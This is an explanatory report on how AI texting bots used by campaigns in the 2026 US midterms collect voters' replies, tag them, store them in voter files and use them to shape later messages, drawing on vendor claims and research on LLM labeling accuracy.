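# Voter data collected by AI campaign texting bots in the 2026 US midterms

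## AI texting bots in the 2026 campaigns

In the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections for the US Congress, some candidates and political groups used texting bots, software that answers voters' text messages for them, to handle part of their contact with voters. The bots write their answers with a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The best-known products of this kind are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A voter who replies to a text about a candidate with a question about property taxes may get an answer within seconds, without anyone at the campaign having seen the question or the answer.

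The software also keeps a record of what the voter wrote. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (NPR, July 12), Javaid (2026) described bots that talk with thousands of potential voters at once, gather what each one wants from a representative, and supply that information for later campaign messages. Javaid states this as fact, though most of the people who describe the tools in the article sell them. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) similarly described bots that hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

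### Why campaigns came to rely on texts

A campaign usually chooses which voters to text, and gets their phone numbers, from a voter file, a database with one record per registered voter. Parties and data firms build these files from public registration and turnout records, and often add data they have bought or collected themselves. Turnout records show whether someone voted, but not for whom.

Mass texting was a fringe tactic when Barack Obama's 2008 campaign took it up. According to Washingtonian (2024), Scott Goodstein, who ran its texting experiments, gave up on using clipboards to collect contact details at a rally with Oprah Winfrey. Speakers instead asked the crowd to text 62262, which spells OBAMA on a keypad, so the supporters who did so texted the campaign before it texted them.

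In peer-to-peer texting, an older method that most campaign texting firms still sell in some form, a volunteer or paid worker sends each message and handles the replies, while software supplies the names and wording. Having a person send each message also served a legal purpose, because federal law required consent for messages from automatic dialing systems. Consumer advocates thought the human involvement was minimal. The Consumer Federation of America's filing *P2P Ex Parte* (2019) cites a platform that promised 3,000 texts an hour for each sender, or one every 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time for reading.

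The market grew sharply in 2020. Fifty-three days before that year's election, HuffPost's *A Firm Aimed At Fighting Disinformation In Political Texting Has Trump Ties* (2020) called texts indispensable because they got past cluttered email inboxes and crowded social media feeds. Josh Justice, the CEO of the peer-to-peer firm Peerly, told Javaid that phone banks had shrunk along with landlines, people had become wary of opening the door to strangers, and social media platforms stand between candidates and voters, whereas a text goes straight to the phone and stays there. Justice expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026. Justice has an interest in saying so, but nobody else in the business seems to doubt that the practice is nearly universal.

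Campaign texting is also widely disliked. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told Javaid that campaign texts sometimes arrived five a day and left her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubted that rescuing a channel people already hate was the best use of AI. Reaching voters by text is also harder now that companies such as Apple offer filters that move solicitations out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

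In an April opinion piece, *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, Tom Carroll (2026), the CEO of the bot firm Convos, argued that a large batch of texts can bring back hundreds or thousands of replies in a short time, and that staff who try to sort them by hand soon fall behind. Some voters ask where to vote, some want to argue, and many just want the texts to stop. Carroll's company charges campaigns to solve this problem, but the problem is real. A campaign that sends a message every second or so cannot hold a conversation with everyone who answers unless software writes most of the replies.

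Campaigns tried AI phone calls before AI texting. *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller* describes an AI caller that a firm called Civox supplied to a Pennsylvania congressional campaign before the 2024 elections. Ashley phoned thousands of voters in a weekend and used their profiles to steer each call toward their key issues. Civox's chief executive expected it to make tens of thousands of calls a day within the year. Then someone used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell New Hampshire residents to skip the state's primary, and federal regulators ruled against AI-generated voices in robocalls. In the spring of 2026, when campaigns were already using AI for text conversations, a Republican operative told Axios that AI phone persuasion was still to come.

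### How a conversation runs

A campaign that hires Convos starts by giving the firm the candidate's biography, platform, policies and event details, co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections. For the April 2026 election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, the firm prepared a bot to support the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, a former Democratic legislator. Deseret News (2026) reports that the bot's material included Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and the election details that voters asked about. A competing firm, aKillion, builds a "candidate persona" from the official platform, voting record and approved messaging, and its bot writes in the candidate's own voice.

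Sellers and reporters use the word loosely when they say these documents "train" the bot. Training a large language model from scratch takes far more text than any candidate has produced. The firms almost certainly give a finished model instructions and the campaign's documents to draw on. CBS News likewise describes models "loaded with campaign-approved material" and told how to engage voters.

Carroll's own description is harder to reconcile with this. He told a reporter for Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) that the Wisconsin bot relied solely on data from the client, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, which use large language models to create new content. Perhaps he meant only the facts in the answers and not the software that words them. Convos advertises replies to whatever a voter asks, in any language, which is very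 difficult to do without a language model. This matters because a model that draws only on approved documents can still misstate them. Nathan Rifkin, co-CEO of the progressive texting firm Scale to Win, told Javaid that false answers were one reason to avoid the technology. Another was that users can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", possibly in the candidate's voice.

Once the bot is ready, the campaign sends a starter text, a first message meant to draw a reply. A person almost always writes and sends it, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist. Wilson runs the Center for Campaign Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes new technology to campaigns on the right. The AI starts responding when the recipient answers. But Missey says Convos's AI agent sends the starter texts itself, so the practice probably varies by firm. Carroll wants starter texts to be short, with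 a sentence, an introduction and a question. One of the Wisconsin messages reached Wisconsin Public Radio, and it is among the few parts of this process that a reporter has seen firsthand. It asked whether the voter had any questions about Taylor's record, introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time" before Tuesday's vote, and closed with "Just reply."

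Most people ignore such a text. When someone replies, the bot answers within 30 seconds, according to Carroll, and goes straight to the question. The number stays active, so a voter can text another question days later. The software can hold thousands of these conversations at once, whereas a volunteer doing peer-to-peer texting can send thousands of messages an hour but hold only a handful of conversations. During the exchange, the software records what the voter says and labels it with details such as the topic and the voter's level of support.

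Some texting bots are designed to refer certain conversations to campaign staff. When Subtext, the company that carries aKillion's text messages, announced their joint product on June 23, 2026, it promised that the product would pass sensitive or complex conversations to a staff member when needed. The announcement also describes the system as "requiring no staff training or manual oversight", but it does not explain what counts as sensitive or how a staff member with no training in the system would take over. Convos, at least in the version sold under its earlier name, PubSent, labeled each reply so that the campaign could see who needed a human follow-up, according to *The Impact*, a newsletter from MFStrategies, a consulting firm that was promoting the product. In that description, staff stepped in after the voter replied. Both accounts are sales copy, and how often staff actually step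 in is unknown.

A voter can also end the conversation by asking the bot to stop. Missey says that Convos honors these requests and can recognize them from context, which matters because many people don't type the standard word STOP. But campaigns often spread their texting over several vendors and numbers, as Carroll concedes, so a voter who opts out of one may still get texts from another.

### The firms and their clients

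Three sellers appear repeatedly in the reporting, including Convos and Vector Political. Convos launched in 2025 and worked with 10 campaigns that year, Carroll told Javaid. It aimed to work with more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. Vector Political, where Marty Santalucia is a partner, focuses on texting with generative AI and had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 by July.

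The third offering is IONCandidate, which aKillion and Subtext sell together. aKillion supplies the AI and Subtext the messaging system. Subtext dates from 2019 and also serves newsrooms, musicians and sports organizations. aKillion's CEO, Aaron Sheeks, told Javaid that many of his current clients were running for office, but did not give a number. The companies also pitch the product to political agencies and to super PACs, the independent groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They tell super PACs that spending less on texting labor leaves more money for advertising.

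These reports don't give a total number of campaigns using the bots. Javaid found the number difficult to establish, and on the eve of the election CBS News reported only that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with the technology. The available figures come from vendors, who have a strong incentive to appear busy, and even at face value they are modest. Convos's fifty or so campaigns are not many for a year when all 435 House seats were up for election, especially since its work isn't limited to congressional races. But a single client can reach many people. Defend Our Courts, the Democratic-aligned group that paid for the Wisconsin bot, told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million voters had received its texts.

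Clients prefer not to be named. Santalucia told Javaid this is because candidates don't want to give away their "secret sauce" and because it is "very muddy" how the public will come to see the tool. In the IONCandidate announcement, for example, Subtext promotes fundraising results for "a major D.C.-focused campaign" and cites an adviser to a 2026 regional campaign without naming either.

Defend Our Courts was an exception because it openly explained why it used a bot. Co-founder Joe Bachman said the group turned to Convos because most Wisconsin residents still didn't know whom to support less than two months before the vote, and that it texted people it had identified as undecided. The group was separate from Chris Taylor's campaign, so a voter could have had a long exchange about Taylor with software the campaign did not run. When Wisconsin Public Radio asked the campaign about the bot,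 a spokesperson answered that it "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race".

### Republicans, Democrats and a reluctant adopter

People in the business generally say Republicans have moved faster. Santalucia sees Democratic campaigns as more hesitant about new technology and Republican ones as more eager to experiment. Wilson suggested to Javaid that the main political arguments about AI matter more to Democrats, because they concern its environmental footprint and its effect on labor and unions. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* found Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

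The firmest numbers come from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body that polled 213 of its members in March 2026. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. The share was 64% among Republican consultants and 49% among Democrats. With only about 96 respondents from each party, this gap is barely statistically significant, but a slightly larger gap the year before (44% to 28%) makes it more credible.

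However, these figures don't measure the use of texting bots. A consultant who asks ChatGPT to summarize a news story every morning counts as a daily user. The survey had no question about bots that converse with voters, and the Republican tools that Axios describes simulate voters' opinions or scan social media. The closest survey question was about custom-built AI for political or campaign use, which 9% of consultants said they used, including 14% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats. That fits the claims of a Republican lead, but the Democratic figure represents only three of 96 people, and the custom-built tools may not be texting bots.

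The clients who have spoken publicly, however, are on the left. Defend Our Courts backed a liberal judge, and Ace Parsi, the candidate at the center of the CBS News report, is a Democrat. Two cases can't overturn the general impression, particularly when most clients stay silent, but they make it unsafe to assume that the party with more AI users also has more texting bots.

Parsi, who was running against the sitting congressman Riley Moore in heavily Republican West Virginia, was an unlikely customer. He told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block new data centers wherever local people had not agreed to them. He said using chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

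The prospect of hearing from more people persuaded Parsi. His campaign stresses making voters "feel seen and listened to", and he came to see the bot as another way to do that. The appeal to an underdog is clear, since the software can talk with far more voters than a campaign's staff and volunteers could reach. His decision also complicates Wilson's explanation of the party gap, because he shared the misgivings about AI that supposedly hold Democrats back, and had acted on them in his data center policy, but still adopted the bot.

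## How a voter's reply becomes a stored record

When a voter answers a campaign text, the campaign usually already knows whose phone it is because the number came from a voter file. The *Elections Organizer Guide*, a manual for campaigns that text voters, advises them to pay only for voters with valid cell numbers. Software can attach a reply from one of those numbers to the voter listed without the sender having to identify themselves, and nobody checks that the sender is that voter.

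A texting firm has a written transcript of every conversation from the start and keeps it unless it chooses to delete it. Phone calls have to be transcribed first. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* describes how the operators of Ashley, the AI caller, could record and transcribe every call, then have a language model reduce pages of transcript to a short list of takeaways.

The software then tags the conversation. A tag might name an issue the voter raised or the feeling a reply expressed. According to Tech Talks Daily (2026), a podcast that interviewed Tom Carroll in May, Convos identifies the "sentiment and alignment" of replies and moves urgent conversations to the front. "Alignment" presumably means whether the voter sides with the candidate. A third-party software directory's listing for *PubSent*, Convos's earlier name, includes topic extraction and a sentiment score out of 100,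 but it may be out of date.

This kind of labeling no longer takes much engineering. Twilio, which carries calls and texts for other businesses, sells a ready-made tool that analyzes transcripts of conversations with AI agents, including their sentiment. Developers can turn it on for one of Twilio's products by adding a single setting, according to the company's *Introducing Conversational Intelligence*.

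Finally, the system saves the tags, the transcript or both. The firms' accounts differ most at this step.

### What the firms say they keep

Subtext makes the most explicit claim about storing replies. In its announcement of IONCandidate, which it sells with aKillion, it wrote that every exchange is "captured, added to the individual voter file" and used to build segments, groups of voters who share tags or other traits. Subtext contrasts these segments with "demographic proxies", meaning the use of age or neighborhood to guess what people want. It also advertises "sentiment-based tagging" and "real-time voter file enrichment".

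Taken literally, this means that each text adds to a record kept under the voter's name. But Subtext did not specify what "added" covers, which could be the whole transcript or a few tags. It also did not say whether the voter file is the campaign's own copy or a database shared with other campaigns. These are sales claims, and nobody outside the two companies appears to have confirmed them.

Carroll, by contrast, told Deseret News that Convos can give campaigns detailed information on which questions, concerns and sources of frustration come up most often. *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026), an April episode of another podcast that interviewed him, Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda, presented the product as a chance to "take the pulse of a targeted group". Both describe summaries, in which no voter needs to be named.

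But Convos must also keep some data about individuals, at least for a while. It has to remember who opted out. The labels MFStrategies described, which show a campaign who needs a follow-up from staff, are useless unless they are tied to particular people. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll complained that delivery statistics don't show whether a campaign identified its supporters or followed up with volunteers. A campaign needs individual records to do either. It is unclear how much of this data Convos passes to its clients, and whether any of it ends up in a voter file.

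Vector Political, the third firm, has disclosed even less. Marty Santalucia told Javaid that the firm was "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before", but Javaid's article has no details about what it stores.

Named records and summaries raise different privacy concerns. A named record may be wrong about a voter, and if it leaks, her neighbors or employer can read it. She might reasonably want to see it, correct it or have it deleted. A summary showing, for example, that a third of replies mentioned property taxes exposes nobody in particular. With summaries, the concerns are whether people who asked a question knew they were also answering a poll, whether some groups are so small that their members are recognizable, and what happens to the underlying conversations.

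Removing names from a transcript doesn't guarantee that the voter can't be identified. *Beyond PII* (2025), a paper on what language models can infer from users' messages, found that tools for removing personal details from text were not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals the writer's city. A campaign that keeps "anonymous" transcripts to illustrate what voters care about may still be keeping information about identifiable people.

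### One conversation and the record it leaves

This exchange and the people in it are invented. The campaign of Alan Pruitt, a US House candidate, texts a voter named Denise to ask whether she has any questions about his plans for the cost of living. She replies that her property tax went up $900 and asks what he will do about it. The bot answers that Pruitt wants a larger federal deduction for state and local taxes. Denise writes back, "Great, another guy with a plan. Mom's care home already takes half my paycheck." In the fifth and last text, the bot tells her that Pruitt supports a tax credit for family caregivers.

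A system that tags replies and adds them to the voter file could end up with this record:

| What Denise stated | What the software inferred | What was already on file |
|---|---|---|
| Her property tax went up $900 | Owns her home; top issue is taxes | Name, address, cell number |
| Her mother's care home takes half her paycheck | Supports a parent; low income | Age 54; household income of $90,000, as estimated by a data firm |
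| "Great, another guy with a plan" | Sentiment 70 out of 100; leans toward Pruitt | No party registration; voted in 2022 and 2024 |

The first row is reasonable, although mentioning taxes first doesn't necessarily make them Denise's top issue. In the second row, the income the software inferred conflicts with the estimate the campaign bought, and nothing in the record shows which is right. The third row is wrong because the software misclassified her sarcasm as praise. The record also contains information about Denise's mother, even though nobody texted her mother.

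A volunteer doing peer-to-peer texting would have saved much less. The *Texter Training Guide* for Spoke, a peer-to-peer texting tool, has volunteers pick the menu option that best fits each reply. They can add tags for details the script doesn't cover, such as a request for a yard sign or a note that the person speaks Spanish. Many Democratic campaigns then send these choices to VAN, the voter database that the party's campaigns share.

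VAN also uses fixed answers. The template in the Kentucky Democratic Party's *Default Survey Questions & Activist Codes for Your Campaign* has a five-point support scale and a question about volunteering. In Texas, a voter's record can take only one answer to each question per day, according to the Texas Democratic Party's *Survey Questions Guide*.

A volunteer might therefore mark Denise as "Canvassed", the code that Kentucky Democrats use for anyone who replies, and put her in the middle of the support scale. If the campaign had set up a question about issues, the volunteer could also choose taxes. The record would probably not mention her mother. GetThru's *What are Survey Questions?* lists free-text answers as an option in ThruText, another peer-to-peer tool, so the volunteer could type a note about her mother, but a volunteer with hundreds of replies to handle has little reason to.

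The fixed codes can also be clearer than a score. The Kentucky Democratic Party's *Spotlight On*, a guide to recording text data, separates hostility from opposition. If someone replies that they are a Republican but isn't hostile and doesn't ask the texts to stop, the guide recommends recording a successful contact and support for the other side. A sentiment score of 20 out of 100 might not distinguish that person from a furious supporter or someone in a bad mood.

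Campaigns could already keep voters' own words before they used AI. The same Kentucky guide recommends asking vendors how to download texting data and notes that at least one can automatically transfer the data for analysis elsewhere. But few campaigns had the staff to read thousands of old conversations. A language model can read and label all of them cheaply, including those that volunteers held before the campaign bought any AI.

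### How accurately software labels open-ended answers

The best available evidence on tagging comes from survey research, where people also answer questions in their own words. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asks people to name the most important issue facing the country and sorts their answers into 49 categories. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), GPT-4o has done this sorting since the survey's 26th wave, replacing the study's research associates. The scheme includes a code for answers too vague to sort, such as "attitudes" or "our future". A campaign's list of issues needs a similar code, or the software will have to assign vague replies to categories that don't fit.

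Language models did poorly on vague answers in a German test. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had three models sort 5,072 answers about why people took part in a survey into 22 categories, then compared the results with experts' codes. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model puts the wrong answers in a category or misses answers that belong there. GPT-4o, the best of the three, averaged about 0.7 across categories. The models scored around 0.9 on common, concrete reasons such as the payment, but between 0.02 and 0.3 on catch-all categories, including the one for people who gave no reason.

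GPT-4o reached 0.87 after further training on 4,048 answers that people had coded, and most of the gain came from those difficult categories. Few campaigns would have thousands of hand-coded replies to train on, though a vendor with many clients might.

Newer models do better, at least on simpler tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models give yes-or-no labels to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled the same texts separately from the same instructions, as did 165 paid online workers. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and considerably more often than the online workers did. A campaign volunteer probably labels replies more like an online worker than like a PhD student,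 so for yes-or-no tags, such as whether a reply mentions taxes, a current model may well be more accurate than the person it replaces.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. They argue that ambiguous texts or unclear instructions often cause these disagreements, and that better instructions reduce them. This is encouraging for anyone writing a list of tags, although some replies have no right tag.

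Models do less well when they have to invent the categories themselves, as a bot must if the campaign wants to find out what is on voters' minds. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and human coders to group 903 answers from European PhD students without giving them any categories. They scored how closely the groupings matched, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical). Agreement averaged 0.61, ranging from 0.35 for a question about improving students' finances to 0.85 for a final "anything else?" question. It fell to 0.54 when the coders and the model combined their categories into broader themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than the model did. All the coders said that the model's results reflected their own categories.

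In a summary, scattered errors partly cancel out, because some replies about taxes are counted under schools and some about schools are counted under taxes, but nothing offsets an error on Denise's own record. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out even in a summary. In the German study, models without the extra training assigned too few answers to the "other" category and often failed to classify answers that gave no reason. A summary with the same flaw would make voters appear to have more definite concerns than they do.

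### Guessing what voters leave out

Tagging a reply by issue stays close to what the voter wrote. Inferring the voter's party or income goes further beyond the reply, and there is weaker evidence that models can do it from a short exchange.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could infer the party of 3,511 Debate.org users who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats (*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, 2026). The model's F1 score was 0.65 from a single argument, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. The researchers also tested it on 1,992 Reddit users, whom they had assigned to a party because other members of a partisan forum approved of their comments. The model scored about 0.61 from a user's comments in a single nonpolitical forum. Combining its most confident guesses across each user's nonpolitical forums raised the score to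 0.80.

Models newer than GPT-4o would probably score higher, but the study's task was also easier than a campaign's. Everyone in the study belonged to one of two parties, while the Wisconsin bot texted people its sponsors had identified as undecided. The Reddit users had also written far more than a typical voter will text to a campaign. A few people do write that much, and Santalucia says some talk to his firm's bot for hours. For someone who sends two texts, the party registration already on file in some states is likely to be a better guide than anything a model can infer from the texts.

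GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the guesses where it reported the most confidence, but about 0.5, no better than chance, where it reported the least. A campaign could save only the confident guesses and leave the rest blank. None of the firms has said it does this.

Income appears harder to infer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether models could infer people's traits from the online ads they saw. From a single browsing session, the model identified party preference 32% of the time, compared with 25% for human judges, and both did poorly on income. Conversations provide different clues from ads, since someone like Denise may mention her paycheck. But "half my paycheck" is a proportion, and the software would need to know the cost of the care home to calculate her income.

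People reveal much more in conversations on personal subjects. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 artificially generated conversations. Its first guess was right 80.4% of the time for demographic and socioeconomic attributes and 74.6% for mental health attributes. At those rates, about two of the nine entries for each person would be false. Attributes such as income relative to the poverty line came up too rarely for a reliable accuracy figure. A campaign bot would normally receive less personal information, because people reveal more when discussing their mental health than when asking about a tax deduction, although Denise brought up her family and her finances in only two texts.

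### Whether people tell chatbots more

Convos co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some voters were more inclined to respond, and had longer conversations, when they knew they were texting an AI agent. He called this evidence anecdotal.

*Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, a 2025 study, asked people who had answered a chatbot's survey questions whether there were topics they would rather disclose to a chatbot than to a human. Fourteen found it easier to disclose to the chatbot, six preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. Those who preferred the chatbot often said that it wouldn't judge them, and gave embarrassing medical questions and relationships as examples of such topics.

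This measures what 64 people thought they would do, not what they disclosed. A survey chatbot also doesn't promote a candidate, and voters may be more guarded with a bot that does. But *Beyond PII* cites earlier research suggesting that chatbots with humanlike traits and persuasive techniques make people more likely to reveal more than they intend. Campaign bots can have both features, particularly bots that write in the candidate's voice.

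There is no good evidence here that voters tell a campaign bot more than they would tell a volunteer. A bot could still collect more because it can always ask another question, while a web form only records what the voter enters and a volunteer with a full queue moves on to the next person. In the survey study, one participant preferred the chatbot to an ordinary open-ended survey, but another found its follow-up questions repetitive.

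### How false information gets onto a record

Sarcasm is the most obvious source of error, though none of these studies measured how often models miss it in text messages. Current models would probably catch Denise's. But a reply such as "can't wait to vote for him" may contain no clue, and a human reader could get it wrong too. Asking the same model again won't help much. GPT-4o gave nearly identical answers when von der Heyde and colleagues ran their test twice, so it would mostly repeat its mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues recommend running several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. According to Tech Talks Daily, Convos uses "multiple validation checks" to keep misinformation out of the bot's answers, but the podcast's description doesn't mention any checks on the tags.

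Software can also identify a reply's tone correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the voter. Someone who is angry about a tax bill isn't necessarily angry at the candidate. Text Request, a texting firm, used Microsoft's AI models to score how positive replies were and automatically opt out people who sent negative ones, according to its *Microsoft Case Study*. This spares people who want to be left alone, but it could also cut off a voter who was complaining about a problem the candidate had promised to fix.

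Other errors occur when the wrong person answers. If Denise's husband picks up her phone and answers the text, his opinions go on her record. The same happens when a parent's name is attached to a number that a grown child uses. When someone gives up a number, the phone company can assign it to a new customer, while an old voter file still links it to the previous one. It is hard to establish how often this happens in campaign data. Akashic's *Unified People Database* advertises that 40% of contact data is outdated, but Akashic sells a product for cleaning up such data.

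Peer-to-peer campaigns have long had ways to catch these mistakes. Kentucky Democrats recommend using the voter's first name in texts, partly because it prompts anyone else who gets the message to say it reached the wrong person. They also have separate codes for wrong numbers and for people who have moved. In one example from the *Texter Training Guide*, someone replies that they aren't Adelaide but love the candidate and will vote for them. The volunteer should choose "Wrong number / Supports CANDIDATE" so that the campaign doesn't credit the stranger's support to Adelaide.

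A bot could recognize that reply too. A stranger who never mentions the mistake is harder to detect. The Wisconsin message, as Wisconsin Public Radio quoted it, invited questions and did not address the voter by name. Someone who wants to know where a candidate stands on taxes has no reason to explain that the number used to belong to somebody else.

A false entry can spread without anyone reading the conversation. GetThru's *Collecting data in ThruText to sync to VAN* says that answers recorded by volunteers go to the voter's VAN record automatically. Those volunteers have at least read the reply and chosen the answer. If a texting bot's tags also sync automatically, Denise could be listed as a likely Pruitt supporter before anyone at the campaign has seen what she wrote.

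## How stored replies shape later messages

Denise's record helps the Pruitt campaign only if it changes what the campaign does next. The sellers describe a feedback loop in which the software records a voter's reply and uses it to shape a later message, which draws another reply. Javaid reported that campaigns use the bots' information to shape later messages but gave no example of a message that changed. No campaign appears to have publicly described one either, which isn't surprising, since so few clients admit to using the bots.

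A bot can use a voter's replies to adjust its answers during the conversation. The campaign can later text the same voter about the issue she raised, send one message to everyone with the same tag, or change what the candidate says to the whole electorate. The evidence is good for adjustment within a conversation and thin for the other three uses.

### Adjusting within one conversation

A language model doesn't retain earlier texts by itself, so each time the voter writes, the software typically sends it the conversation so far, along with the campaign's instructions and documents. The model then generates a reply based on that material. Denise got a text about a tax credit for caregivers because the model had just received her complaint about her mother's care home. Tailoring a reply in this way doesn't require a tag or a voter file.

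Outsiders can test this part by texting a bot. In *political spam*, a personal blog post, Bedor described a conversation with "Emma", who claimed to represent a group called Friends for Peace. Emma engaged more when Bedor posed as a confused grandparent than when Bedor professed love for her. Bedor couldn't prove that a language model was writing the texts, but the repetitive phrasing and earnest replies to Bedor's absurd characters made it likely.

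Emma was promoting a cause rather than a candidate. The website she linked to carried a notice that Clock Tower X distributed its material on behalf of the State of Israel. Brad Parscale, who ran digital operations for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, founded the firm. Responsible Statecraft reported that texts in the name of Friends for Peace asked Americans for their views on Israel and pushed links to the firm's websites and videos. A sender who asks for people's views first could choose follow-ups to match, but neither account shows what happened to the answers after the conversation ended.

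### Later messages to one voter or a segment

Subtext claims that IONCandidate can support both kinds of later message. In Subtext's announcement, aKillion's Aaron Sheeks says candidates can "turn those conversations into donation campaigns and real-time voter mobilization". The company says it builds segments from what people write, but it gives no example of a resulting text. The claim is plausible because tags, segments and personalization are standard features of Subtext's messaging system.

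The best-documented case of individual tailoring in 2026 used voter files and web searches rather than replies. David Kloiber, a candidate in a Democratic primary for a US House seat in Kentucky, sent tens of thousands of letters that an AI app had written individually, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands*. He and a friend collected details about each voter and replaced the voter's name with a number. The app then wrote a letter in Kloiber's voice that linked those details to one of his planned bills, and their system put the name back in. One letter praised a woman's translations of Euripides. Another thanked a man's wife for her service as a nurse, though she had never been one. Neither Kloiber nor his friend had checked every letter. The mailing cost a little under $50,000.

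A campaign with a modest budget can therefore already write to each voter separately, but it often has nothing interesting to write about. Kloiber said most of the people who contacted him had received a letter that mentioned little more than their street and the fact that they had voted in the last two primaries. Replies to a texting bot could provide more material, because a voter who complains about a $900 tax increase has given the campaign information that isn't in the voter file.

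Suppose the Pruitt campaign sends Denise, the invented voter, two more messages. Ten days after the conversation, the campaign texts her about her tax increase, repeats Pruitt's plan for a larger federal deduction and asks whether taxes are still her biggest worry. She answers, "Sure, that and everything else." The software adds a second tax tag to her record, which makes taxes look better established as her top issue, although the campaign brought them up this time.

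Three weeks later, the campaign texts everyone whose record lists taxes as their top issue and a lean toward Pruitt, thanking them for their support and asking for $15. Denise gets the text because the software mistook her sarcasm for praise. She doesn't reply, and her record doesn't include the reason. Her mother's care home hasn't come up since the first conversation.

Segments lose information even when the tags are accurate. The tag "property taxes" records a topic but not a position, so people who share it can want opposite things. Denise wants a smaller tax bill, while a retired teacher with the same tag may want the county to collect more for its schools. A text promising tax cuts would suit only Denise.

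### Changing the message for everyone

If enough people raise the same concern, a campaign can change its speeches, ads or platform. The summaries Convos described to Deseret News would contain enough information for this, but it is unknown whether any client has acted on them.

AI callers appeal to campaigns partly because of their cost. Shamaine Daniels, whose Pennsylvania campaign used the AI caller Ashley, told Tech Policy Press that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost her campaign much less. Ashley could also ask open-ended questions. Daniels said her platform might have been very different if she had been able to listen to voters this way in earlier races, but she didn't point to a policy that changed.

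The closest American evidence comes from door-knocking. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, wrote in *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* that canvassing programs were using AI to synthesize conversations with voters and "sharpen persuasion targeting". It also described a congressional campaign that connected its database to Claude so that any staff member could ask about the latest results from the field in ordinary language. The process is the same except that human canvassers talk to the voters, so some campaigns are more likely to be doing something similar with texts. However, Higher Ground Labs wants more progressives to adopt AI, and it didn't give an example of a message that changed.

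*AI and Voter Engagement*, an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a clearer example, Takahiro Anno's independent campaign for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno used an AI avatar on YouTube to answer 8,600 questions over 17 days, and he worked hundreds of comments on his manifesto into a revised platform. He came fifth out of 56 candidates. Voters could read the revised platform and judge what had changed.

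### Predicting the concerns of people who never replied

Most recipients never reply, so a campaign that wants to tailor later messages to them has to guess what they would have said. In Wisconsin, just over 10,000 of the 1.1 million people who received the bot's texts answered, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

To do this, an analyst would train a statistical model on the people who replied to find which details in the voter file tend to go with each concern. Homeowners over 50 might often mention property taxes, for example, and renters under 30 might mention rent. The analyst would then use the model to score people who never replied on each concern. A neighbor of Denise's who has ignored every text could end up in the property tax segment because people like Denise mentioned property taxes in their replies.

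Campaigns have long used polling data to predict the views of people who weren't polled, and they could do the same with text replies. None of the three texting firms has said that it does so. For Subtext, doing so would also weaken its sales pitch, because predictions about people who never wrote back have to rely on the demographic proxies that the company says its conversations replace. Overton Blue, which Kloiber co-founded to sell his tool to other campaigns, advertises that it avoids such predictions. Its sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, promises to research each person instead of extrapolating from a subset.

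The main danger is that people who reply differ from people who don't, even when their voter file records match. If 200 homeowners over 50 reply and 80 of them mention property taxes, the model would estimate that 40% of such homeowners care about the issue. But if people who care about it are twice as likely to reply, the true share is only 25%. Collecting 20,000 replies instead of 200 wouldn't help, because the estimate would still be 40%. To measure the error, the campaign would have to survey a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

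Other firms try to do without replies. Axios reports that Republicans use Aaru, a company that simulates groups of voters with AI agents that campaigns can poll. Axios does not indicate that these simulations use data from texting bots.

### Microtargeting before the bots

In campaigns, microtargeting means choosing messages for small groups or individuals. Tech Policy Press traces its use of data to before Barack Obama's campaigns, naming Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief strategist, and earlier figures. Bush's 2004 campaign combined voter files with commercial data on what people bought and read. It surveyed a sample of voters and used the answers to predict the views of the rest.

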